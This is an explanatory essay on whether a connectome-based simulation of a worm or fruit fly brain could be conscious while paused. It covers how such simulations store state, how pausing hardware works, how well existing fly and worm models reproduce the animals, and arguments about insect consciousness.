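# Can a Simulated Worm or Fly Brain Be Conscious While the Simulation Is Paused?

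## What the question asks, and what a pause does to a simulation

A connectome simulation is a computer program that imitates an animal's nervous system using a map of how the animal's neurons connect. The program advances in small steps, and whoever runs it can pause it between any two. Suppose someone pauses a simulated fruit fly just after its sugar-sensing neurons begin to fire. The numbers that describe each neuron stay unchanged in memory or on disk until someone resumes the program, whether a second or a decade later. Does the simulated fly feel anything while paused?

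Such programs spread beyond laboratories in September 2026, after the research institute HHMI Janelia and Google Research released a map of the male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, which contain about 166,000 neurons. *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome* (Webb, 2026) reports that within weeks hobbyists had used the map to build hundreds of demonstrations, including a fly that lives on a computer desktop and one connected to Super Mario 64. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations' code and found that most lack a full loop from sensation to movement. He states that virtual fly brains are not conscious. Webb thinks they are unlikely to feel anything, but admits to a nagging sense of wrongness about the demonstrations.

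### The terms

Consciousness, in the sense at issue, is experience: there is something it is like to be the system. A person who tastes sugar is conscious of sweetness in this sense whether or not she reflects on it. (Webb calls this sentience and keeps "consciousness" for self-awareness.)

A connectome records which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses, the junctions through which one neuron acts on another. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* dates the field from the 1986 publication of the first connectome, which covered the 302 neurons of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. FlyWire, a project that mapped the brain of an adult female fruit fly, lists 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Mineault describes a connectome as a large matrix, in which the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the number of synapses from neuron *j* to neuron *i*. To turn this matrix into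 a simulation, a programmer has to add rules for how the neurons behave.

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, distinguish different senses of the word "simulation". In the loosest sense, one physical system simulates another when an observer interprets the states of the first as representing the states of the second. A climate model simulates a storm in this sense because people interpret its variables as pressure, temperature and wind. Implementing a computation requires more. The machine's physical states must change as the computation requires across the whole range of inputs, including those it doesn't receive on a given run.

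Computationalism about consciousness is the view that performing the right computation is enough for experience. On this view, if a living fly tastes sweetness because of the computation its neurons perform, a laptop that performs the same computation tastes it too.

Substrate independence is the claim that the same mind could exist in different materials, provided the right organisation is kept. If an engineer replaced each neuron in a brain with an electronic part that responded to every signal as the neuron did, someone who accepts substrate independence would expect the mind to survive. People often hold both views, but someone could accept the electronic brain and still deny that an ordinary computer running a program has the right organisation. Kanai and Ma leave open whether digital computers have it.

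One thing supervenes on another if the first cannot differ unless the second does. The picture on a screen supervenes on the pixels, since no one can alter the picture without altering the pixels. Physicalists hold that experience supervenes on the physical world in roughly this way, and the paused fly simulation raises the question of which physical facts matter. Experience might depend on the machine's arrangement at a moment, which a pause leaves intact. Or it might depend on what happens in the machine over a stretch of time, a claim that philosophers have made more precise as the activity thesis.

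The question about pauses asks what would follow if the running simulation had experiences. It matters only on that supposition, but it takes no side on whether the supposition is true. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, argue that even a program reproducing the biophysics of the relevant part of a human brain would not be conscious. They base this on integrated information theory, which treats consciousness as an intrinsic property of certain physical systems, and they point out that a simulated giant star does not bend space-time around the computer. If they are right, the simulated fly feels nothing whether it is running or paused. Kanai and Ma answer that calling something a simulation does not settle the matter by itself, and that a critic has to name the structure the simulation lacks.

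### A state and a rule

What a halt does to a program depends on what a program of this kind is. Kanai and Ma write a deterministic system that takes inputs and gives outputs as a set of states *X*, a starting state, a transition function δ and an output function *o*. Each step then has the form

*x*(*t* + 1) = δ(*x*(*t*), *i*(*t*)),

where *x*(*t*) is the present state and *i*(*t*) the present input. The output at that point is *o*(*x*(*t*)). The letter *t* counts steps. Nothing in the formula stands for how long the machine takes over a step, or how long it waits before the next.

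The model that many of the hobby projects descend from fits this description closely. Shiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, gave each of 127,400 fly neurons the same simple behaviour, known as leaky integrate-and-fire. A neuron has a voltage *v*, which sits at −52 millivolts when nothing happens, and a quantity *g* that sums up the recent signals from other neurons. Two equations govern them between spikes:

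d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* − *V*rest)) / *T*  and  d*g*/d*t* = −*g* / τ.

The first equation moves the voltage towards a target that *g* sets, and back to the resting value *V*rest as *g* fades. The time constant *T* is 20 milliseconds, so in a tenth of a millisecond the voltage moves about 1/200 of the way to the target. The second equation makes *g* fade with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds. When the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires a spike, its voltage returns to −52 millivolts, and it stays inactive for 2.2 milliseconds. The spike takes 1.8 milliseconds to affect the neurons downstream, where it raises or lowers *g* by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse in the connection.

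The update rule consists of these equations and the wiring. The state is everything else that the next step depends on: each neuron's voltage and *g*, the time left before a neuron that has just fired can respond again, and the spikes that have been sent but have not yet arrived. In a network that learns, the state also includes the strengths of the synapses, because they change.

### Two neurons and four steps

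Two neurons, A and B, are enough to show what happens when such a program stops. To keep the arithmetic easy, the resting voltage is 0 and the threshold is 10. At each step, a neuron loses half its voltage to leakage and adds any input it receives. If the total reaches 10, the neuron fires, its voltage drops to 0, and its spike reaches the other neuron at the next step. A receives an outside input of 6 at every step. A spike from A adds 10 to B, and a spike from B subtracts 4 from A. A starts at 6 and B at 8.

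| Step | Neuron A | Neuron B | Spike on its way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 8 | none |
| 1 | 3 + 6 = 9 | 4 | none |
| 2 | 4.5 + 6 = 10.5: fires, back to 0 | 2 | from A to B |
| 3 | 0 + 6 = 6 | 1 + 10 = 11: fires, back to 0 | from B to A |
| 4 | 3 + 6 − 4 = 5 | 0 | none |

Suppose we run it again and halt after step 2. We save three facts to a file: A is at 0, B is at 2, and a spike is travelling from A to B. We switch the computer off, and a year later we load the file and apply the rule. At step 3, A reaches 6 and B reaches 11, so B fires. At step 4, A is at 5 and B is at 0. These numbers match the table because the machine did the same sums on the same figures. The argument applies to a network of any size, since equal states and equal inputs give equal next states at every step for as long as the program runs.

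This holds only if the file contains the whole state. If the file leaves out the travelling spike, B reaches only 1 at step 3 and stays silent, so A stands at 9 after step 4 instead of 5. The same problem occurs in practice. NEST, a widely used simulator, cannot save a complete simulation. NEST's *Store and restore a network simulation* demonstrates the consequence on a network of 2,500 neurons, saving the voltages and the connections with their strengths after one simulated second. When the simulation resumes from the saved file, the neurons fire in a somewhat different pattern than when it continues directly with the spikes in transit intact.

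Random input is a further complication. Shiu and colleagues built their model in the simulator Brian 2 and stimulated its sensory neurons with randomly timed input. A computer draws such randomness from a generator that has its own state. According to the documentation for Brian 2's *restore function*, a restored network continues exactly where it left off, including its random input, if the user also restores the generator's state. By default, Brian 2 does not restore that state, and the spikes after the pause then differ from those of an unbroken run, much as two unbroken runs with different random numbers differ from each other. Neither this fault nor a spike missing from the saved file depends on how long the pause lasts.

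### Why later reports cannot settle the matter

A report is an output, and outputs depend on the simulation's state. For a fly, "report" has to include any behaviour. In the model of Shiu and colleagues, for example, it could be the firing of MN9, a motor neuron that helps to extend the feeding tube. If a richer simulation could talk, someone might ask it after a pause whether it had felt anything while it was halted. It would give the same reply that it would have given to the same question at the same step if no one had ever halted it.

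That cuts both ways. If the program answers that it noticed no gap, this does not show that nothing was there to notice. If it answers that it hung motionless for an eternity, the unbroken run would have produced that sentence too, after no pause at all. In terms of probability, let *R* be the report. Then

P(*R* | experience during the halt) = P(*R* | no experience during the halt),

and by Bayes' rule evidence that is equally likely on two hypotheses leaves their odds where they were. The equality follows from what a halt is. The state does not change, so even if there were an experience during the halt, it could leave no trace in the state for a later report to draw on. People who wake from sleep are better placed, because their brains go on changing through the night and a dream can leave a memory.

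Salom (2020), in *The hard problem and the measurement problem*, uses a related fact about speed to argue that classical physics cannot explain consciousness. He reasons that agents inside a closed simulation can judge the passage of time only by other events in the simulation, so they cannot detect that the whole simulation has slowed down.

The word "closed" matters because a program with access to the outside world can find out that time has passed. Linux keeps one clock that counts the time a machine spends suspended and another that doesn't, so a program can subtract one reading from the other to learn how long the machine was suspended. The Linux manual's *time_namespaces(7)* explains how an administrator can keep both clocks consistent when a program is saved and restored, though not the clock that gives the date. *What can change after C/R* lists what can change when a program is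 restored with CRIU, a Linux tool for freezing and restoring programs. The list includes the program's recorded start time and the identifying numbers of its network connections.

A simulated fly with a body has clearer clues that it was paused. boat.horse's *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a fly simulation that sees through a webcam and drives a small walking machine, whose motion sensors feed back into the fly's sense of balance. If the program sends nothing for half a second, the machine's motors stop. When the program resumes, the simulated neurons would receive a changed scene and signals from a body at rest. This input arrives only after the pause. It is evidence that a pause occurred, but it doesn't help determine whether there was any experience during it.

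### What goes on in the hardware

A simulation is paused when its updates have stopped and its state remains, whatever the electronics are doing. Their activity during a pause varies a great deal.

Any view about long pauses must also cover the very short ones that occur in every ordinary run. The simulation described on boat.horse has 166,700 neurons and advances in ticks of 20 milliseconds of fly time, each made up of 200 updates. On an ordinary processor a tick takes about 85 milliseconds, or about 0.4 milliseconds per update. Between ticks the program reads its sensors and sends out its commands while the neurons' values stay the same. On a graphics card a tick takes only 14 milliseconds, so a program that had to keep pace with the real world would have nothing to compute for 6 milliseconds in every 20, though the hardware would stay fully powered. One second of fly time contains 10,000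 updates, so it also contains thousands of points at which one update has finished and the next has not begun.

An operating system can also pause a program and give the processor to another. The fly's voltages then stay in powered memory while the other program runs. The pause can come in the middle of an update, when half the neurons have their new voltages and half still have the old ones, so the system has to save the program's place in its instructions along with the numbers. CRIU can freeze a running program, write its state to disk, and later restore it to run exactly as it was at the time of the freeze, on a different machine if necessary.

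Whole computers can be paused too. *System Sleep States* (Wysocki, 2017) describes the ways Linux does this. In the lightest sleep state, the system freezes all user programs and suspends its timekeeping, and the processors enter their deepest idle states. In standby, the system also takes all but one of the processors offline, but the core logic stays powered, so no state is lost.

A processor runs in step with an electrical clock signal, which engineers can stop while leaving the power on. In a chip designed for this, the storage circuits then hold their voltages steady and nothing switches. A little current still leaks through the transistors, and each storage cell still uses power to hold its value against disturbance.

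Main memory, by contrast, stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor, and the charge drains away in a fraction of a second unless the chip reads it and writes it back. In the state called suspend-to-RAM, Wysocki explains, nearly everything in the computer goes into a low-power state except the memory, which refreshes itself to keep its contents. This complicates the question of whether the halted fly is doing anything, because the chip rewrites every bit of its stored state many times a second, but only to keep the numbers the same.

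In hibernation, the system writes an image of its memory to disk and then cuts the power to almost all the hardware, including the memory. The fly remains only as a pattern of magnetised patches on a hard disk or trapped charge in a solid-state drive. The drive's atoms still jostle with heat, as in any solid, but no circuit is at work. On waking, the computer starts a fresh copy of the operating system, which loads the saved image and overwrites itself with it.

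In the extreme case, the state of a paused simulation could be printed on paper. The model of Shiu and colleagues has two main numbers per neuron, or 254,800 in all. At five hundred to a page, they would fill about 510 sheets, leaving aside the spikes in transit and the wiring. With those added, the stack would hold the same information as the disk. Someone would have to type the numbers into a computer that has the update rule before the simulation could continue.

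Kanai and Ma hold that a static file containing a connectome does not physically realise the dynamics they think consciousness may depend on. A saved state also includes the voltages at the moment of saving, but it is just as static. They say very little about pausing itself, only that it raises questions of temporal continuity, which matter ethically and metaphysically but do not show that the simulation fails to realise the right organisation.

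These differences in hardware raise problems both for the view that experience needs physical activity and for the view that an intact state is enough. Anyone who holds the first view has to say whether leaking current or the refreshing of memory counts, and if not, why not. On the second view, the question is whether the 510 sheets of paper have experiences too.

### Halted and quiet

A simulated brain can also be inactive while the simulation is running. Shiu and colleagues assumed that their neurons never fire without input. When stimulation ends, every voltage in the network drifts back towards −52 millivolts, and a tenth of a second after the last input has faded, less than one per cent of the gap remains. The network is then quiet. The program still applies the rule at every step, but the rule leaves a voltage of −52 millivolts unchanged.

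An experimenter could not tell from a list of the voltages whether the network was quiet or halted, but could find out by stimulating it. If the experimenter stimulates the sugar-sensing neurons of a quiet network, their spikes start to spread within a couple of simulated milliseconds, and MN9 may soon begin to fire, because the program was still running the network's computation even while nothing changed. In a halted network, that computation has stopped, so the same stimulus has no effect until someone resumes the program.

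A simulation can also be halted while its network is highly active. In the simulation on boat.horse, any stimulus above about 7 millivolts sets off a loop of some 410 neurons that fire 400 times a second and never settle down, which keeps the whole network active. If that simulation is halted after such a stimulus, the file contains neurons about to fire and spikes on their way to their targets, with no updates to carry them on. "The neurons were inactive" is true of both the quiet network and the halted one, so it matters which one an argument is about. An argument that silent neurons can contribute to experience might apply to the quiet network without applying to the halted one.

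### The possible answers

If the simulation has experiences while it runs, one answer is that it has none while it is paused. On this view, experience stops with the last update before the pause and resumes with the next one, so the simulated fly's experience of sweetness has a gap that the fly can never detect.

Another possibility is that the halted system does feel something. It might feel the same sweetness it felt at the last step, for as long as the state lasts, whether a millisecond or a century. In a more cautious version, only some halted systems feel anything, for instance one whose state is held in powered memory but not one saved on a disk in a drawer.

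The question may also be ill-formed. Perhaps a system can't have or lack an experience at a single instant, just as a song has no tempo at an instant. Or any experiences a simulated fly has may occur in simulated time, in which case "during the pause" refers to a period of the operator's time that corresponds to no part of the fly's life.

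## Could a running worm or fly simulation feel anything?

Each of those answers assumes that the simulation has experiences while it runs. For a copy of a worm or a fly, that would normally mean that the living animal feels something and that the program reproduces whatever makes the animal feel it. A program might also have experiences that the animal lacks, but then its resemblance to the animal would be no reason to think it does. It is easier to start with the programs, because their builders have published what they contain.

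### The worm: 302 neurons and still no working copy

*C. elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long, with the smallest nervous system that anyone has seriously tried to copy. A 2025 essay in the magazine Asterisk recounts the attempts. In 2004, a group at Hiroshima University described a simulated worm that reacted to virtual pokes on the head. The group had the wiring diagram but did not know the electrical properties of the connections, so it used machine learning to find values that made the simulated worm react like a real one. The values in a real worm's neurons may differ from the ones it found.

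The best-known attempt, OpenWorm, began with a New Year's resolution that the engineer Giovanni Idili posted on Twitter in 2010. In *OpenWorm*, Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014) describe its design as a modular engine that joins simulated neurons to a simulated soft body. The project's later overview, also titled *OpenWorm*, describes a nervous-system model, c302, and a body model, Sibernetic, which moves through a simulated fluid or gel. The researcher David Dalrymple, who had a parallel project at MIT, wrote in 2011 that he would be extremely surprised if the problem were still open in 2020, but he gave up the project in 2012. According to the Asterisk essay, OpenWorm has made no substantial progress in ten years towards a scientific simulation of the whole brain because of a lack of data.

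The missing data describe how the synapses and neurons behave. A synapse count does not show how strongly each synapse acts or, in many cases, whether it excites or inhibits. The map also omits each neuron's firing threshold and how its membrane stores charge. Electron microscopes, which produce the maps, work only on dead, sliced tissue. Researchers traditionally measure a living neuron's electrical properties by attaching an electrode to it, and a skilled experimenter can measure about three neurons at once.

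Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, used light to avoid this obstacle. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to a focused beam and glow more brightly when active. Every 30 seconds they stimulated one neuron for a fraction of a second and recorded how the others in the head responded. With 113 worms they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. Only 1,310 pairs, or 6 per cent, passed a strict test for a reliable signal from one neuron to the other. Many pairs with a direct synaptic connection passed a test for the absence of a signal.

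The team also built a simulation from the connectome and stimulated the same neurons in it. Real responses tended to be larger where the simulation predicted large ones. But over all pairs, its predictions were less accurate than guessing the average response every time (*R*² was below zero, where 1 is perfect agreement). The team then optimized the strength and sign of every connection in the connectome, without adding new ones, and the agreement was still poor.

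One reason is that neurons also signal outside their synapses. They release small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with the right receptor. When Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that cannot release these chemicals normally, the signals followed the wiring somewhat more closely. Peptides can also reverse a connection's apparent effect. The neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY with glutamate, but it excites AIY because it also releases a peptide. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* provides a draft map of this second network. The network is dense, and several of its hubs are neurons that researchers had barely studied.

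Newer worm models use more measurements. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* models a core set of neurons that govern forward and backward movement. It stimulates the simulated neurons one at a time to produce a map that can be compared with the one from living worms. Without a stimulus, the network settles at a fixed point, with the neurons for forward movement more active than those for reversing. *From small brains to smart machines*, a 2026 review, describes a model that links detailed neurons to muscles, a soft body and a simulated environment. These models capture parts of the worm's activity and movement, but none can yet predict what a real worm will go on to do from the same starting conditions, including after a poke, which is the test the Asterisk essay proposes.

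### The fly: one adjustable number and 164 tests

Models based on wiring alone have been more successful for the fly than for the worm. Shiu and colleagues gave all their model neurons the same threshold, leak and delays, which they took from earlier studies. They adjusted only one number, the strength assigned to every synapse. They chose it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, the feeding motor neuron MN9 fires at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

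They then tested the model's predictions on living flies. In the largest test, they activated 106 types of neuron in the model, one type at a time, and used light to activate the same types in real flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make MN9 fire, and ten of those made the flies extend the feeding tube. Four of the 95 types that it predicted would not make MN9 fire also made the flies extend the tube. Of all 164 predictions the team could test, 91 per cent were right.

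That figure includes many easy predictions. Most neuron types don't affect the feeding tube, so always answering "no effect" would have scored 92 out of 106 on the largest test, compared with the model's 101. Without that test, the model's accuracy was 84 per cent. But some of its correct predictions were hard to guess. Researchers had thought that one group of taste neurons, called Ir94e, attracted flies to food. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, and in living flies they did.

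A control experiment showed that the details of the wiring matter. Shiu and colleagues randomly shuffled the connection strengths while keeping their overall distribution. Sugar activated MN9 in every simulation with the true strengths, but in only one out of 100 with shuffled strengths.

The model's neurons are all silent at rest, and inhibiting a silent neuron changes nothing. This probably explains why the model wrongly predicted no effect from a cell type called Phantom, which seems to trigger feeding by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. The model also failed on a cell type called Usnea, which appears to depend on neuropeptides that the model leaves out. The team also had to assume that glutamate always inhibits. When they assumed that it excites instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the rate of false positives in the largest test rose from 1 to 16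 per cent.

More than 99 per cent of the simulated neurons stay silent throughout these experiments. Weak stimulation of the sugar neurons activates 45 of the 127,400 neurons, and the strongest activates 455. Each run simulates one second, which takes about five minutes to compute on a single processor thread. The model works well for its intended purpose, which was to identify the neurons that matter for feeding and grooming, not to simulate a fly's whole life.

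### A body for the model

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks to food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the company's chief executive, Andregg (2026), called the fly "a real uploaded animal". He wrote that nobody knows what its experience is, but that the company takes the possibility that it has experiences seriously and is working to give it a rich environment. When a reporter pressed him for The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), he went further, saying the fly was "conscious in a limited sense" because it can smell, see and taste.

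Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the system works. Contact with virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons in Shiu and colleagues' brain model, which then runs for 15 milliseconds. The program reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands out of the brain and turns it into instructions such as "walk forward" or "turn left". Separate controllers, which other researchers had trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, its sensory input changes, and the cycle repeats. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each command neuron should affect the movement.

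A second model, of the fly's visual system, feeds activity into the brain model, but the company calls this activity "somewhat decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does. That weakens Andregg's claim that the fly can see. His post also credits the fly with "91% behavior accuracy", a number The Verge's reporter could not interpret. The number matches the share of correct predictions in tests by Shiu and colleagues, which mostly examined whether activating a type of neuron makes a fly extend its feeding tube. Those tests did not measure how closely the simulated fly's walking and grooming resemble a real fly's.

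The main criticism is that the simulated body produces most of the behavior. In a living fly, some 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's commands into leg movements, and Eon's system contains none of them. According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a simple script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) could replace the connectome and the video would look much the same. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) makes the same point with a random number generator in place of the brain. The foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, wants builders to show that a model's neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's.

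In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) carried out a version of this swap. They took a network based on the worm's connectome and trained a second network to translate its activity into the walking of a fly's body. A worm has no legs, so the skill must have come from the training. We may therefore learn very little about a connectome from seeing a simulated animal walk convincingly.

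### The male fly and its video games

Eon used a map of a female fly's brain that stops at the neck. The male map of September 2026 removes one of the gaps in that approach because it also covers the nerve cord, which links the brain to the muscles. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* describes the map as seamless. Mineault calls the addition of the nerve cord a potential game changer for simulations, because a programmer can now connect the simulated nervous system to a virtual body with far fewer shortcuts.

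The popular demonstrations mostly take other shortcuts. Slashdot's *Male Fruit Fly Brain Trained to Play Doom* (2026) covers a version of the shooting game in which each frame stimulates the simulated fly's sensory neurons. The fly that plays the rhythm game Beat Saber has overlearned a single track, and its author said it makes little use of what it sees. Mineault found that programmers in other projects had trained a flexible decision-making program on top of the connectome, or used the standard training method for neural networks on a system that included it. With enough training, such a system can learn to play from almost any network that responds differently to different images, so he considers the connectome irrelevant in these cases.

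### What the models leave out

The programs differ, but the fly models that people have discussed as possible minds share most of these gaps:

- Learning. The strengths of the synapses in the model of Shiu and colleagues never change. Andregg concedes that Eon's fly cannot form long-term memories.
- Chemistry. The model has no neuropeptides or hormones, and it treats neurons that release dopamine or serotonin as ordinary excitatory cells. Hunger, arousal and mating state all change how a real fly reacts to the same taste, and the model has no equivalent for them.
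- Activity at rest. A living brain is never silent, but the simulated one is silent until someone stimulates it.
- The cells themselves. Real neurons have branches that process signals locally, and some communicate through direct electrical junctions or without firing spikes. The microscope images behind the female map do not show the electrical junctions.
- Metabolism. A simulated neuron needs no food or oxygen and cannot tire or die. For most purposes that is harmless, though some theorists, among them the neuroscientist Anil Seth, think consciousness may depend on such processes.
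- Most of the body. Eon's fly has 87 joints but no gut to fill and no tissue to injure.

Whether any of these gaps matters for experience depends on what gives a living fly its experiences, if it has any.

### Do the living animals feel anything?

The most influential argument for insects comes from the biologist Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein, in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness* (2016). They start from the neuroscientist Björn Merker's argument that the most basic kind of experience in vertebrates depends on structures in the midbrain, not on the cortex. Part of his evidence came from children born with almost no cortex, who are awake, turn towards people and objects, and show pleasure and distress. According to Barron and Klein, the midbrain combines information about the animal's surroundings, movements and needs into a single model of the animal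 in space, which the animal uses to decide what to do next. They argue that this is enough for a simple point of view on the world.

They then identify structures in the insect brain that do the same job. One of them, the central complex, tracks which way the insect is facing as it turns. They conclude that if performing this function is enough for experience in a vertebrate, it should be enough in an insect too.

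Barron and Klein conclude that nematodes, the group of worms that includes *C. elegans*, fail their test. They find no structure in the worm that builds such a model, and nothing in its behaviour that requires one. A hungry worm moves around more and leaves the area, whereas a hungry ant or bee heads for a place where it has found food before, even when it can't see or smell any.

The argument depends on its premise about the midbrain. Many neuroscientists think that human experience requires the cortex, and they interpret the evidence from children born without one differently. Even if Merker is right, the midbrain has many functions, and the one Barron and Klein picked may not be the one that matters for experience.

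Other evidence for feeling in insects doesn't depend on the midbrain. In *Can insects feel pain?* (2022), Matilda Gibbons and colleagues reviewed the research using eight criteria, including whether an animal weighs injury against reward, tends its wounds, and learns from harm in ways beyond habituation. Adult flies and mosquitoes met six of the eight. None of the criteria proves that an animal feels pain, because a mechanism without feeling could satisfy each of them. But the same kind of evidence persuades people that crabs and octopuses feel pain.

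In *"All animals are conscious"* (2024), the philosopher Kristin Andrews uses such criteria to make a case for including the worm, pointing out that *C. elegans* satisfies several of the markers that researchers use for other animals. Experiments have shown that worms have dedicated neurons for detecting harm, learn to avoid bacteria that made them ill, and, when hungry, will cross a repellent barrier to reach food that they would leave alone when well fed. Anyone who relies on markers then has to accept that worms are probably conscious, discard the markers that worms satisfy, or stop using markers to decide which animals are conscious.

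Andrews chooses the last option. She thinks researchers need a well-supported theory to settle which animals are conscious, and that they are more likely to find one if they start by assuming that all animals are conscious and study how their consciousness differs. An animal with 302 neurons would then be a convenient place to look for the simplest form of experience. Her proposal is about how to do the research, so it gives a reason not to rule worms out but adds little evidence that they feel anything.

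In April 2024, Andrews and the philosophers Jonathan Birch and Jeff Sebo launched the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which hundreds of researchers have since signed. The signatories see strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, and at least a realistic possibility of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. They do not mention nematodes. They consider it irresponsible to ignore a realistic possibility of consciousness when making decisions that affect an animal. The declaration is a statement of expert opinion and contains no new experiments, but it shows that taking fly experience seriously is no longer eccentric.

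### Does a copy inherit the animal's claim?

Birch extends this reasoning to computers in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). He calls an animal a sentience candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility that it has feelings, one that would be irresponsible to ignore. The evidence must also be rich enough to help people work out what might harm the animal. Insects qualify. He then asks what would happen if a project such as OpenWorm succeeded with a sentience candidate.

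Birch argues that if engineers emulate an insect's whole brain, and the emulation shows the same behaviour that led people to consider the insect a sentience candidate, people should treat the emulation as a candidate too. Experts disagree about whether feeling requires only the right computation or also living tissue, and nobody can currently settle the dispute. If that uncertainty justifies caution with the insect, it also justifies caution with the emulation. Proponents of integrated information theory would reject this conclusion for any program on an ordinary computer, but Birch's argument requires only that they might be wrong.

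The argument applies to an emulation that reproduces the features that suggest the animal can feel, and today's programs mostly don't. For the fly, these features include learning from harm and tending its wounds, and the model by Shiu and colleagues can do neither. Bitter taste does reduce the model's response to sugar, which looks like a conflict of motives. But this is just one set of neurons inhibiting another, with no hunger that could change the outcome.

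The central complex is a more interesting case because the map includes its wiring. Shiu and colleagues mention that a similar model of simple neurons has reproduced the activity of the fly's internal compass, in which a bump of firing moves around a ring of cells as the fly turns. A simulation that used its compass to steer would have a small part of what Barron and Klein consider important. Eon has not reported compass activity in its fly, and both *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* and the Carboncopies Foundation include it in their lists of results to look for.

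A simulation's behaviour cannot settle whether it feels anything. Birch and Andrews have warned about a "gaming problem" with chatbots, which learn from human writing and can therefore produce the signs of feeling without having any feelings. The leg controllers in Eon's simulated fly learned to imitate real flies. When the simulated fly rubs its antennae, the movement looks right because of that training, so it is much weaker evidence of feeling than the same movement in an animal.

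Defenders of the simple models could reply that the missing details may not matter. Andregg was struck by how much the model of Shiu and colleagues gets right even though its neurons are all identical, and he took this as a sign that the brain's architecture holds most of the information. A reader commenting on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* adds that artificial neural networks keep working after engineers delete connections or round off their numbers, and that a brain should be at least as robust because it evolved in noisy conditions. Another reader answers that such damage consists of many small, independent errors, which tend to cancel out. Leaving out a whole signalling system is a different kind of error. For example, a tiny dose of LSD transforms experience by acting on a few types of receptor throughout the brain.

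The second reader has the stronger argument, at least for the worm, where measurements by Randi and colleagues show that leaving out the peptides changes which neurons respond to which. Nobody has made comparable measurements across the whole fly brain. Shiu and colleagues tested the fly's feeding and grooming circuits, partly because other researchers had already worked out what those neurons do.

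None of this proves that the programs feel nothing, since a poor copy of a fly might still happen to perform some computation that is sufficient for experience. But many other programs also perform complicated computations. If the model doesn't reproduce whatever matters for experience in a fly, the fact that it was based on a fly's brain is no reason to think it more likely to feel something than those programs are.

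### How much of the condition is met today

For experience that a program has because it copies an animal, the two requirements combine as

P(the copy feels) = P(the animal feels) × P(the program reproduces what matters, given that the animal feels).

Nobody can put reliable numbers into this formula, but it shows where the worm and the fly differ. The first factor has fairly strong support for the fly and much weaker support for the worm. The fly's second factor is low at present because existing models leave out learning, internal needs and most of the brain's chemistry, and because their most lifelike behaviour comes from other software. The worm's second factor is lower than forty years of having its wiring diagram might suggest, because simulations still fail to predict how signals spread through a living worm's head.

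So there is little reason to think that any worm or fly simulation running today has experiences that a pause could interrupt. This is mostly because the models have gaps, which further work could close. The male map has already supplied the missing nerve cord, and measurements like those of Randi and colleagues could supply the strengths and signs of connections. A simulation with these additions would be as easy to pause as today's.

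## What happens when living nervous systems are stopped and restarted

Living nervous systems are much harder to stop than programs, but some recover after being stopped. Researchers have revived worms from liquid nitrogen and from ground that froze in the last ice age, and heart surgeons regularly cool patients until their brains show no measurable electrical activity. These are the closest biological parallels to a paused simulation, and the patients can report afterwards what they remember.

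### Frozen worms

Vita-More and Barranco (2015), in *Persistence of Long-Term Memory in Vitrified and Revived Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested whether a memory can survive vitrification, which cools tissue so that its water becomes a glass-like solid without forming ice crystals. They used imprinting, a kind of early learning. A young worm that smells the chemical benzaldehyde while it has food is more strongly drawn to the smell as an adult. The researchers exposed larvae to benzaldehyde for eight hours. The next day they plunged the larvae into liquid nitrogen for 30 minutes and rewarmed them in a water bath, and nearly all of them survived.

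Five days after training, when the worms were adults, the experimenters placed them on the centre line of a square dish with benzaldehyde at one end. They scored each worm's position from −6 to +6 every 15 minutes for an hour. Trained worms scored about twice as high as untrained ones, whether or not they had been in liquid nitrogen. Trained worms that had never been cooled averaged 4.23, and the vitrified ones averaged 0.72 less, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The experimenters froze other trained worms slowly and kept them at −80 °C for two weeks. Only about a fifth of the slowly frozen worms survived, but the trained survivors still preferred the smell.

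This is a single study by researchers with a stake in the result. Vita-More (2015) writes in *Persistence of Long-Term Memory in Vitrified and Revived Simple Animals* that the grant came from Alcor, an organisation that preserves people at low temperatures in the hope of reviving them, and that she had been a member for 25 years. No independent group has replicated the experiment, according to Radomski and Vita-More (2026) in *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*. The experiment also does not show whether the memory lay in altered synapses or in some chemical state of the cells.

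The larvae had a day to consolidate what they had learned before the experimenters cooled them, which may have mattered. *Insulin Signaling and Dietary Restriction Differentially Influence the Decline of Learning* reports that a cold shock, which interrupts protein production, abolished the memory worms showed 16 hours after training but not the memory they showed immediately afterward. But Tran reports in *Icing Worms to Prolong Memory* that worms, which normally remember smells for two or three hours, forget them more slowly when kept on ice.

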